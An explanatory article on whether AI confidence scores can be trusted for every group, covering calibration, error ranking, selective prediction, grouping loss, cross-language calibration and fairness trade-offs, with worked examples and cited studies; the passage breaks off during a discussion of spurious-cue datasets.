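# Whether AI uncertainty estimates can be trusted for every group: how averages mislead, and how to audit before deferring

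## Confidence scores, deferral and the measures used to judge them

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means judging how much to trust each of a model's predictions. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each prediction, a number meant to give the chance that the prediction is right. A low score means high uncertainty. A hospital or company can use these scores to let the system decide the high-confidence cases and pass the others to a person. Researchers call passing a case to a person deferral.

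ChestLink, a program for reading chest X-rays, reports automatically only on high-confidence cases without abnormalities, according to its maker, Oxipit, in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* Radiologists read the rest. ChestLink holds the first European class IIb CE mark for automatic reporting, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. It could not work alone in the United Kingdom, because the law still requires a human to sign every report.

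Danish researchers tried ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. According to *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the program sorted each image into "high-confidence normal" or not, and two thoracic radiologists supplied the correct answer, with a third for disagreements. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), reports that ChestLink marked 130 images as high-confidence normal, 10 of which were abnormal. It therefore answered 8.5% of the cases itself and was wrong on 7.7% of those. The same ten misses make up 0.9% of the 1,100 abnormal images in the test, so the error rate depends on the choice of denominator, which also matters for every measure below.

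### Where the confidence comes from

A neural network that sorts images into $K$ categories ends in $K$ raw values, $z_1$ to $z_K$. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the largest of these is the usual confidence score:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For a yes-or-no finding, such as fluid around a lung, the network typically produces one number between 0 and 1, and confidence grows with its distance from 0.5. This score requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

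Other methods measure how much a prediction changes when the model changes slightly. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for eight chest findings on 137,593 X-rays. They then used Monte Carlo dropout, running every image through the classifier 30 times and switching off a random tenth of the units in certain layers each time. The spread of the 30 outputs is the uncertainty. A deep ensemble uses separate models instead. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Disagreement among the networks signals uncertainty. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina and found that those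 that need more computing did not consistently beat the simple softmax score.

Users can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This stated confidence is generated text and need not match the model's internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that stated confidence exceeds accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

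### Calibration

Five invented scans show how the common measures work. The table lists them in descending order of confidence. In each row, the last two columns give the results if the system answers that scan and all those above it, and defers the rest.

| Scan | Confidence | Prediction | Share answered | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
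| C | 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| D | 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| E | 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the cases scored 0.8, 80% should turn out as predicted. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

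where $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat P$ the confidence. No finite sample holds enough cases at exactly 0.8137 to test this, so evaluators put cases with similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over $M$ bins, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

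Here $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of cases. Suppose one bin holds the three scans scored above 0.8 and another holds the remaining two. In the upper bin, the average confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.67, a gap of 0.23. In the lower bin, the figures are 0.65 and 0.50, a gap of 0.15. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the scans, three fifths and two fifths, gives an ECE of 0.20.

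Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but too confident. They attributed this partly to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so overconfidence is not a fixed trait of neural networks.

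A confidence score can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If one scan in ten is abnormal, a program that gives every scan a 10% chance of abnormality is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a radiologist choose which scans to open. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make this point about constant predictors in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, so they also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. For the five scans it is 0.237. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a part that shrinks as the confidence score gets better at separating likely successes from likely failures, so a model can lower its Brier score by improving on either.

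A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its confidence scores can be trusted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) applied the Brier score to the stated confidence of 15 language models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser.

### Ranking errors and leaving cases unanswered

For deferral, the order of the scores can matter more than their size. Error AUROC measures this order as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks errors no better than chance, and 1 means every error has higher uncertainty than every correct prediction. The five scans contain two errors and three correct predictions, which make six pairs. Five pairs are in the right order and one is not, because C is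 wrong but has higher confidence than D, which is correct. The error AUROC is therefore 0.83. In the chest X-ray classifier of Hauke and colleagues, using the output's distance from 0.5 as the confidence score gave an average error AUROC of 0.74 across the eight findings, and adding the dropout spread raised it to 0.77.

A model's confidence scores can rank problems well even when the scores are too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and then state its chance for each. The stated chances were far too high, but more often than not they were higher for the problems the model went on to resolve than for those it did not. A developer could lower the inflated numbers to match the success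 rate without changing their order. As Rabanser explains, no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can fix a ranking error.

Selective prediction puts the order to work: the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model answers case $x$ and 0 if it defers. Two quantities then describe the result, here in the notation of Fisch and colleagues with the ordinary error count as the loss:

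$$\text{answer rate} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{E\bigl[\mathbf 1\{\hat Y \ne Y\}\, g(X)\bigr]}{E[g(X)]}$$

The answer rate, which papers call coverage, is the share of cases the model handles itself. The selective error, often called selective risk, is the error rate among those cases. In the Danish test, the answer rate was 8.5% and the selective error was 7.7%.

Whoever sets the confidence threshold must also decide how to apply it when a model checks for several findings. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) use held-out images to tune either one threshold for all four findings or a separate one for each. Under one of their rules, an image goes to an expert only if the model is uncertain about all four findings. With a stricter rule, the model would answer fewer images from the same scores.

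To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers draw the risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes sorting the predictions by confidence, keeping the top fraction, and computing the error rate among those kept, for every fraction from the single most confident case up to the full set. The last two columns of the table are such a curve. The area under it, AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this area as the average of the selective errors at equally spaced answer rates. For the five scans that average is 0.197. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that deferring at random would on average give a flat curve at the overall error rate, which for these scans means an AURC of 0.40. The best possible order,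 with both errors last, gives 0.13.

Comparing 0.197 with another model's AURC can mislead, because a model that makes fewer errors tends to get a lower AURC even if it ranks them no better. A common correction subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the model's error rate, which leaves 0.067 here. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) warns that the corrected figure still depends on overall accuracy.

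### When to defer

None of these measures fixes how many cases a person should see. That depends on what errors and reviews cost, and Chow gave the standard answer in 1957. Let an error cost 1 and a review cost $c$, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the prediction for case $x$ is wrong. Answering then costs $\eta(x)$ in expectation and deferring costs $c$. Chow's rule takes the cheaper option:

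$$\text{defer } x \text{ when } \eta(x) > c$$

The single figure $c$ has to cover the reviewer's time and also the mistakes that the reviewer will make.

The rule does not require the exact probability, only which side of the threshold each case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows for a choice between two answers. With $c = 0.2$, the right decision is to answer "disease" whether the chance of disease is 0.88 or 0.96. Even the correct side of the threshold can be hard to get from a deep network, whose probability estimates are difficult to obtain, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

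A confidence score that is calibrated only on average can lead the rule to answer cases it should defer. Suppose 200 scans all have a confidence of 0.92, and each review counts as 0.10 of an error. The model errs 2% of the time on half of the scans and 14% of the time on the other half. The halves might differ in a spurious cue, such as a medical device visible in the image. The average error rate is 8%, as the score implies, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Since 8% is below 10%, the rule answers all 200 scans, with 16 expected errors. If it used the true probability for each scan, it would answer the first half and defer the second, with 2 expected errors and 100 reviews, which together count as 12 errors instead of 16. The extra loss falls entirely on patients in the second half, whose scans the system should have deferred.

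### Prediction sets

Some systems return a set of possible answers, or an interval for a quantity, instead of one answer with a score. Split conformal prediction can build such prediction sets around any model. The developer sets aside labelled cases not used in training and measures the model's error on each, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer. To cover the truth 90% of the time, the developer takes a cutoff near the 90th percentile of these values (with 99 cases, the 90th smallest). For a new case, the set contains every answer whose value does not exceed the cutoff. If the new cases come from the same population as the ones set aside, the set contains the truth with probability at least 90%, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces large sets. Rabanser points out that an operator can defer when a set exceeds a chosen size. The 90% guarantee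 is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the whole population but not necessarily within each part of it.

### Three questions and one average

A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it helps to separate three questions. The first is whether the confidence values are right, which is calibration, and ECE measures it. The second is whether the score ranks errors below correct answers. Error AUROC measures this directly, while AURC reflects ranking along with other factors. The third is whether the decision is good once a person or another system has dealt with the deferred cases, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

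In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Maganti and Gowda (2026) tested uncertainty methods on programs that trace vessels, skin lesions and polyps in images. Better calibration did not go with better error ranking. In four of nine combinations of dataset and network, error AUROC disagreed with the share of errors caught by reviewing the most uncertain 20%. That share itself assumes that the reviewer corrects every error. Hauke and colleagues passed their classifier's output to an AI agent that either committed to a diagnosis or escalated the case. The agent committed to a wrong diagnosis on 8.5% of findings with above-median uncertainty when it received raw numbers, and on 2.7% when it received the same information as a simple warning flag. The underlying ranking was identical in both cases. The test was a simulation without clinicians, so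 the size of the effect with a radiologist in the agent's place is unknown.

All the usual measures, including ECE and the Brier score, also count each case once, so a small group has little effect on the result. A group here is any identifiable part of the population on which people use a model, such as patients of one hospital, speakers of one language, people at one stage of a disease, or a combination of these. Groups may overlap. An overall error rate is the average of the error rates of non-overlapping groups, weighted by their size, so a group with 2% of the cases gets 2% of the weight. If the model errs on 30% of that group and on 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate is 5.5%.

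Selective error weights a group by its share of the answered cases, so a group that the system mostly defers gets even less weight than its share of all cases. Error AUROC is calculated over pairs of one error and one correct prediction. If a group supplies 2% of the errors and 2% of the correct predictions, only 0.04% of the pairs have both cases from that group. Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires confidence scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, which the everyday measures do not require.

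The average in the chest X-ray review depends heavily on how the datasets are weighted. Vasilev and colleagues put the average share of images sorted without a radiologist at 42.3%, which is the result when each of the review's twelve datasets counts equally. Counting each of the 2.9 million images equally gives about 77%, because three very large studies supply 98% of the images. The other nine datasets, including the Danish hospital data, barely affect that result.

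## How a score can be calibrated overall and wrong within groups

Suppose a model gives 1,000 cases the same confidence score, 0.8. Group A contains 900 of them, and the model is right on 740, or 82%. Group B contains the other 100, and the model is right on 60, or 60%. Overall it is right on 80% of cases, which matches the score, so the ECE is zero. Yet for group B the score is 20 percentage points too high. The ECE misses this because group A has 20 more correct predictions than 80% accuracy would give and group B has 20 fewer, so the two errors cancel.

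Suppose the system answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.75, meaning the operator accepts an error chance of up to 25%. All 1,000 cases pass, and the selective error is 20% overall, 18% in group A and 40% in group B. Group B has a tenth of the cases but a fifth of the errors, and none of its cases are deferred to a person. Moving the threshold does not help because every case has a confidence of 0.8, so the system either answers all of them or defers all of them.

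The error in B becomes visible only when the evaluator sorts cases by something other than their score. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, define a signed calibration error for any set of cases $G$:

$$c(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} (\hat p_i - y_i)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The result is −0.022 for group A and +0.20 for group B. ECE applies the same comparison to sets of cases with similar scores, but cases can be grouped in other ways. Höltgen and Williamson trace the habit of grouping by score partly to weather forecasting, where evaluators had the forecasts and the outcomes but not the information behind the forecasts.

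Language models show the same pattern. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They scored its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Across all 5,000, confidence was close to the share of correct answers. When they split the results by nationality, confidence was still satisfactory for Americans and French people but badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

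A model can also be overconfident for every group, but by very different amounts. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the overconfidence of a tree-based model, XGBoost, by race and education. It ranged from 1.7 points for people of Asian or other origin with some college education to 11.6 points for Hispanic college graduates. In nine of the groups, accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, while average confidence stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. Lowering all the scores by the average overconfidence would leave some groups underconfident and others still overconfident, like A and B.

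### Grouping loss

A confidence score reduces a case to one number, so cases with quite different chances can get the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a set of people. Everybody in one part of the set could have cancer, while only 20% of the people in the other part do.

The cost of such mixing has an exact definition. Let $S$ be the score, $Y$ the result (1 or 0) and $Q$ the true probability that $Y$ is 1, given everything in the input. Let $C$ be the average of $Q$ over all cases with the same score. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

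$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Kull and Flach showed in 2015 that a split of this kind exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any loss whose average is lowest only when the model states the true probabilities. The irreducible part comes from chance in the outcome, so no model can remove it. The other two parts together are the model's excess loss over the best possible predictor. One of them, grouping loss, is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score.

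In the example of A and B, suppose that only group membership affects the chance of being right. The Brier score is then 0.16, made up of zero calibration loss, 0.0044 grouping loss and 0.1556 irreducible loss. The score is 20 points off for every case in B, yet grouping loss is less than 3% of the total because grouping loss is an average of the squared gaps, weighted by group size. In Chen and colleagues' birth-date test, the estimated grouping loss for Mistral-7B was also small, at 0.002 next to a Brier score of 0.114, despite the poor results for Indian and Chinese people. A low grouping loss over the whole population therefore does not show that the score is calibrated within each group.

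Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe $Q$ for a single case, which turns out right or wrong only once. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux estimate a lower bound instead. They sort the cases into bins by score and split the data in half. On one half, a decision tree divides each bin into regions with different success rates, using the features that the network computes just before its output. On the other half, they measure the success rate $\hat\mu_j$ in each region $j$ and compare it with the rate $\hat c$ of the whole bin:

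$$\text{explained grouping loss in a bin} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,(\hat\mu_j - \hat c)^2$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of cases in region $j$ and $n$ is the number in the bin. If a bin with a success rate of 0.7 splits into equal halves with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0.01. The method then subtracts two effects that inflate the estimate, which are chance differences between success rates based on few cases and the mixing of slightly different scores in one bin. The final result is a lower bound because it leaves out differences within a region.

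They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On the ordinary ImageNet test images, they found little or no grouping loss. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated on these images after recalibration, yet strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another. A text classifier showed no sign of grouping loss on the five question topics used in its training, but clear signs on five new ones. Grouping loss therefore seems larger where the data differ from the training data. Groups that are rare in the training data may be at risk for the same reason, although these tests did not examine groups of people.

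### What recalibration can repair

The usual repair for a badly calibrated model is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw values by one number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence score, and a $T$ below 1 raises them. If the model chooses between two answers, lowering a score of 0.8 to group B's true accuracy of 0.60 requires a $T$ of 3.4, while raising it to group A's 0.82 requires 0.9, so no single value corrects both groups.

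More flexible methods have the same problem. Isotonic regression, for instance, can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, but it still maps 0.8 to one number for both groups. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that remapping a score can reduce only the calibration part of the loss. In their example, a language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the score to 0.8 reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. All of the remaining 0.16 is grouping loss, because anyone who knew which questions involve converting between minutes and hours could predict every error. Reducing the grouping loss therefore requires information beyond the score, such as the group itself. Multicalibration uses this information to correct scores for many overlapping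 groups at once.

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, reports a real case of cancellation in a decision model, a language model adapted to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of text. The test covered 11 datasets in 27 European languages. The largest model's ECE was 0.016 when pooled over all the data, but 0.035 when computed within each dataset and then averaged. Small samples tend to raise ECE, but they do not explain the signed errors, which ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on judgements of grammar. The single temperature chosen for the whole model reduced the error on only 7 of the 11 datasets. Temperatures fitted separately to each dataset would have ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5.

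A single temperature can also fail when a model is miscalibrated in the same direction for every group, because the groups may need different amounts of correction. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two language models were overconfident in both languages. The best temperature for Qwen was 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic. For Jais, it was 3.4 in English and 5.7 in Arabic. The Arabic and English questions came from different exams, so language may not be the only cause of these differences.

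How much this matters depends on the decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, study the regret of a decision rule, which is its expected cost above that of a rule that knows the true probabilities. They split it into a part that recalibration removes and a part due to grouping loss. Let $t$ be the threshold that suits the costs, $p$ the score and $c$ the observed success rate at that score. If an error costs 1 and a review $1-t$, the calibration part is

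$$|c - t| \ \text{ if } p \text{ and } c \text{ lie on opposite sides of } t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

As with Chow's rule, only the side of the threshold matters. The grouping part has no exact formula in these terms, because it depends on how many true probabilities lie on the wrong side of the threshold. It does have an upper bound, where $GL$ is the grouping loss at that score:

$$\text{grouping regret} \le \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{GL + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\right)$$

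For groups A and B with a threshold of 0.75, the calibration part is zero and the bound on regret is 0.0167, or 16.7 errors per 1,000 cases. The actual regret is 15 errors. Answering everything produces 200 errors, while deferring group B produces the equivalent of 185, made up of 160 errors and 100 reviews that each count as a quarter of an error. Recalibration would not reduce this difference. With a threshold of 0.5 there would be no regret, since the AI is right more than half the time in both groups. Grouping loss does the most damage when the calibrated score is close to the threshold, which is also where decisions about deferral are hardest.

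The 2025 work tested the theory on hate-speech detection with 6 models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimated calibration part closely tracked the benefit of recalibrating with isotonic regression ($r^2 = 0.88$), whereas ECE and similar measures predicted it poorly. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining the last layer, or training a second model on the inputs and the score together, improved results further. The estimated grouping part explained about half the variation in these further gains, while ECE, Brier score and AUC explained at most a tenth. An operator can therefore estimate in advance whether recalibration will be enough.

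### Calibration across languages

Language is one of the best-studied ways to group a language model's cases. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two human-translated multiple-choice tests. MMMLU covers general knowledge in 15 languages, and Belebele covers reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

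On the multiple-choice benchmark MMMLU, LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% over the other 14 languages. Its accuracy also fell, from 61% to 41%. Seven of the eight model families had a higher ECE outside English, and the eighth, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated everywhere. The size of the gap varied a lot. Qwen3, whose training text spans 119 languages, had an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the other languages. When LLaMA3 wrote out its answers to factual and mathematical questions, its ECE was also higher outside English, roughly double when averaged over four ways of measuring confidence.

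ECE measures the size of each gap but not its direction, which differed between models. Aya, a multilingual model, had an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%, so a threshold on its scores would let many errors through. LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, which leads to unnecessary deferrals. Its average confidence over all languages was 36%, only 7 points below its accuracy, but its average ECE was 22%, so some scores must have been too high and others too low. Using one temperature for all languages reduced Aya's ECE from 24.4% to 15.4% but raised LLaMA3's slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%. Zhou and colleagues then took LLaMA3's confidence from earlier layers, chosen separately for each language, and recalibrated it by language, which reduced its ECE to 3.1%.

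A model can have a low ECE in a language where its answers are little better than guesses. LLaMA3's second-lowest ECE was in Yoruba, at 8.2%, but it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

Newer models show smaller gaps that still matter for deferral. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (November 2026), Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 leading open decision models in 14 languages, comparing each of the others with English on the same items. In English, average confidence was within half a percentage point of accuracy. In the other languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence was greater than in English for 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

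Du and colleagues then set a threshold for each model at which 95% of the answered English cases were correct. At the same thresholds, accuracy averaged 92.6% in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate among answered cases was twice as high in Tamil as in English, even though the models answered fewer cases in Tamil. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 each lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

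Imam's results are compatible with this, although Imam concludes that calibration depends on the task and not the language. On reading and topic questions translated into 26 European languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied between languages by about as much as chance would produce. But Imam's test had 1.4 points of sampling noise, and Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by less than one point in German, French and Spanish. They also found that accuracy held up across languages on topic questions and fell most on questions about knowledge, inference and toxicity. A test of easy tasks in well-resourced languages would therefore miss most of the problem.

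How evaluators build a test can also hide a group's accuracy loss. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points on items translated by people and 0.6 points on items translated by a language model. Part of this difference came from the choice of tasks and languages. But when they gave the models both translations of the same items, the machine version was easier in all 23 comparisons.

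Calibration can also vary within a single language. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used questions in nine languages about world facts and about local history and culture. Calibration was significantly worse on the local questions. Published figures for commercial models can be even narrower in scope. *ConfidenceBench* gives an ECE of about 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only on English questions.

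### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

Calibration within every group is one idea of fair treatment. Another is equal error rates, so that ill people in every group are equally likely to be missed. A model generally cannot achieve both. The table shows an invented test that gives each person a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2 and flags those with 0.8.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
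| Scored 0.8 | 50 people, 40 ill | 20 people, 16 ill |
| Scored 0.2 | 50 people, 10 ill | 80 people, 16 ill |
| Share who are ill | 50% | 32% |
| Ill people missed | 20% | 50% |
| Healthy people flagged | 20% | 6% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the test misses half of the ill people in Y and only a fifth of those in X. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova showed why. Let $r$ be the share of a group that is ill, known as its base rate, and let $PPV$ be the share of flagged people who are ill. With $FNR$ for the share of ill people missed and $FPR$ for the share of healthy people flagged,

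$$FPR = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

The formula follows from counting. Flagged ill people make up $r(1-FNR)$ of the group. Multiplying by $(1-PPV)/PPV$, the ratio of healthy to ill people among those flagged, gives the share of the group that is healthy and flagged. Dividing that by $1-r$, the share that is healthy, gives the $FPR$. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $FNR$ but different base rates, their $FPR$ must differ, unless the test flags no healthy people or no ill people.

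Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version without a threshold in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both. The scores in the table fail the second condition, because ill people average 0.68 in X and 0.50 in Y.

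*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) shows that a calibrated model can equalise one kind of error across groups, but only by withholding information from the group it serves better. The model does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. To bring the average score of ill people in X down to 0.5, it would have to give all 100 people in X a score of 0.5. The scores would still be calibrated, but they would no longer distinguish between people in X.

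A model can still be calibrated in every group. A correction that uses group membership could remove the 20 points of overconfidence in group B without making group A's scores any worse. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) explains that, in general, a developer can make predictions equally trustworthy for all subgroups without making them less useful, but cannot make them equally useful without losing trustworthiness.

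Because of this conflict, even correct scores cannot give the groups equal treatment in every respect. For a confidence score, the outcome is whether the prediction is correct, so the base rate is the model's accuracy in the group. If "ill" in the table is read as "predicted correctly", and the system answers the cases scored 0.8 and defers the rest, its selective error is 20% in both groups, but it answers half of the cases in X and only a fifth of those in Y. Du and colleagues met this trade-off when they needed a stricter threshold to restore 95% accuracy among the answered cases in Tamil. The answer rate fell to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

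An operator can equalise the deferral rates instead. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated systems that pass the least confident cases from a small language model to a larger one, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. With one confidence ranking for all four languages, the share of cases passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. A fixed quota for each language removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy. It did not guarantee equal accuracy across languages, because they differed in how often the small model was wrong and how often the larger model could correct its errors.

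## How uncertainty can rank errors well overall and badly within a group

A confidence score can be calibrated within every group and still not help find the errors inside a group. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases. Group A has 900 cases, all with confidence 0.95, and the model gets 45 (5%) wrong. Group B has the other 100, all with confidence 0.60, and the model gets 40 (40%) wrong. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups.

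The 85 errors and 915 correct predictions make 77,775 pairs. In the table, a pair in the right order counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

| Error from | Correct prediction from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 34,200 | 34,200 |
| A | B | 2,700 | 0 |
| A | A | 38,475 | 19,237.5 |
| B | B | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| All | All | 77,775 | 54,637.5 |

The pooled error AUROC is 54,637.5 divided by 77,775, or 0.70. Within each group it is 0.5, no better than chance, because every pair is tied. The score beats chance overall only because it separates group B from group A.

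If the operator defers 10% of the cases, those cases are exactly group B. The selective error falls from 8.5% to 5%, but a rule that deferred everyone in B would achieve the same without any confidence score. All 45 errors in A remain. If reviewers have time for only 50 cases, the operator has to pick them from B at random, and the model will still be wrong on about 40% of the B cases it answers.

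Language models show a similar pattern when each question counts as a group. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, had five open models answer mathematics and science questions many times each, and computed confidence in four ways from the models' word-by-word probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, its ranking of answers to the same question was close to chance. An operator could use such a score to decide which questions to defer, but not to choose among several answers to one question.

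### Five datasets with a shortcut

The ranking within a group can also be worse than chance, so that deferring more cases makes the remaining answers less accurate. The founding study of this problem, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), used five datasets with a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that usually accompanies the correct answer in the training data but is not what the model should detect. Each group is one combination of correct answer and cue.

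| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, from photographs of celebrities | Gender | Blond men, 0.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird, from photographs | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land, 1.2% |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid but no device, 4.9% |
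| CivilComments | Toxic or not, from online comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it, 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | Implied sentences with such words, 0.7% |

In the X-ray task, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so many patients with fluid have a tube and most patients without fluid do not. A network can therefore score well on average by detecting the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet. Because the absence of a tube counts strongly against fluid in the network's prediction, it can be confident when it misses them. Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened this shortcut by selecting training images so that tube and fluid were both present or both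 absent in 90% of them, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary hospital data.

They trained one standard network per dataset to minimise the average loss, without telling it the groups. Their main confidence score is a rescaled softmax probability. For two possible answers and a probability $\hat p$ for the chosen one, it is

$$\hat c = \tfrac12 \log \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The score is 0 when the network is undecided and grows without limit as $\hat p$ approaches 1. The rescaling does not change the order of the cases. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout with 10 runs per case.

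Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the system answered fewer cases. For the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy when the system answers everything, the results followed three patterns:

- On CelebA, accuracy fell. The network was right on fewer than half of this group to begin with, and its most confident predictions were the most likely to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers add that it never rose by more than 10 points until the system was answering so few cases that the estimates were noisy.
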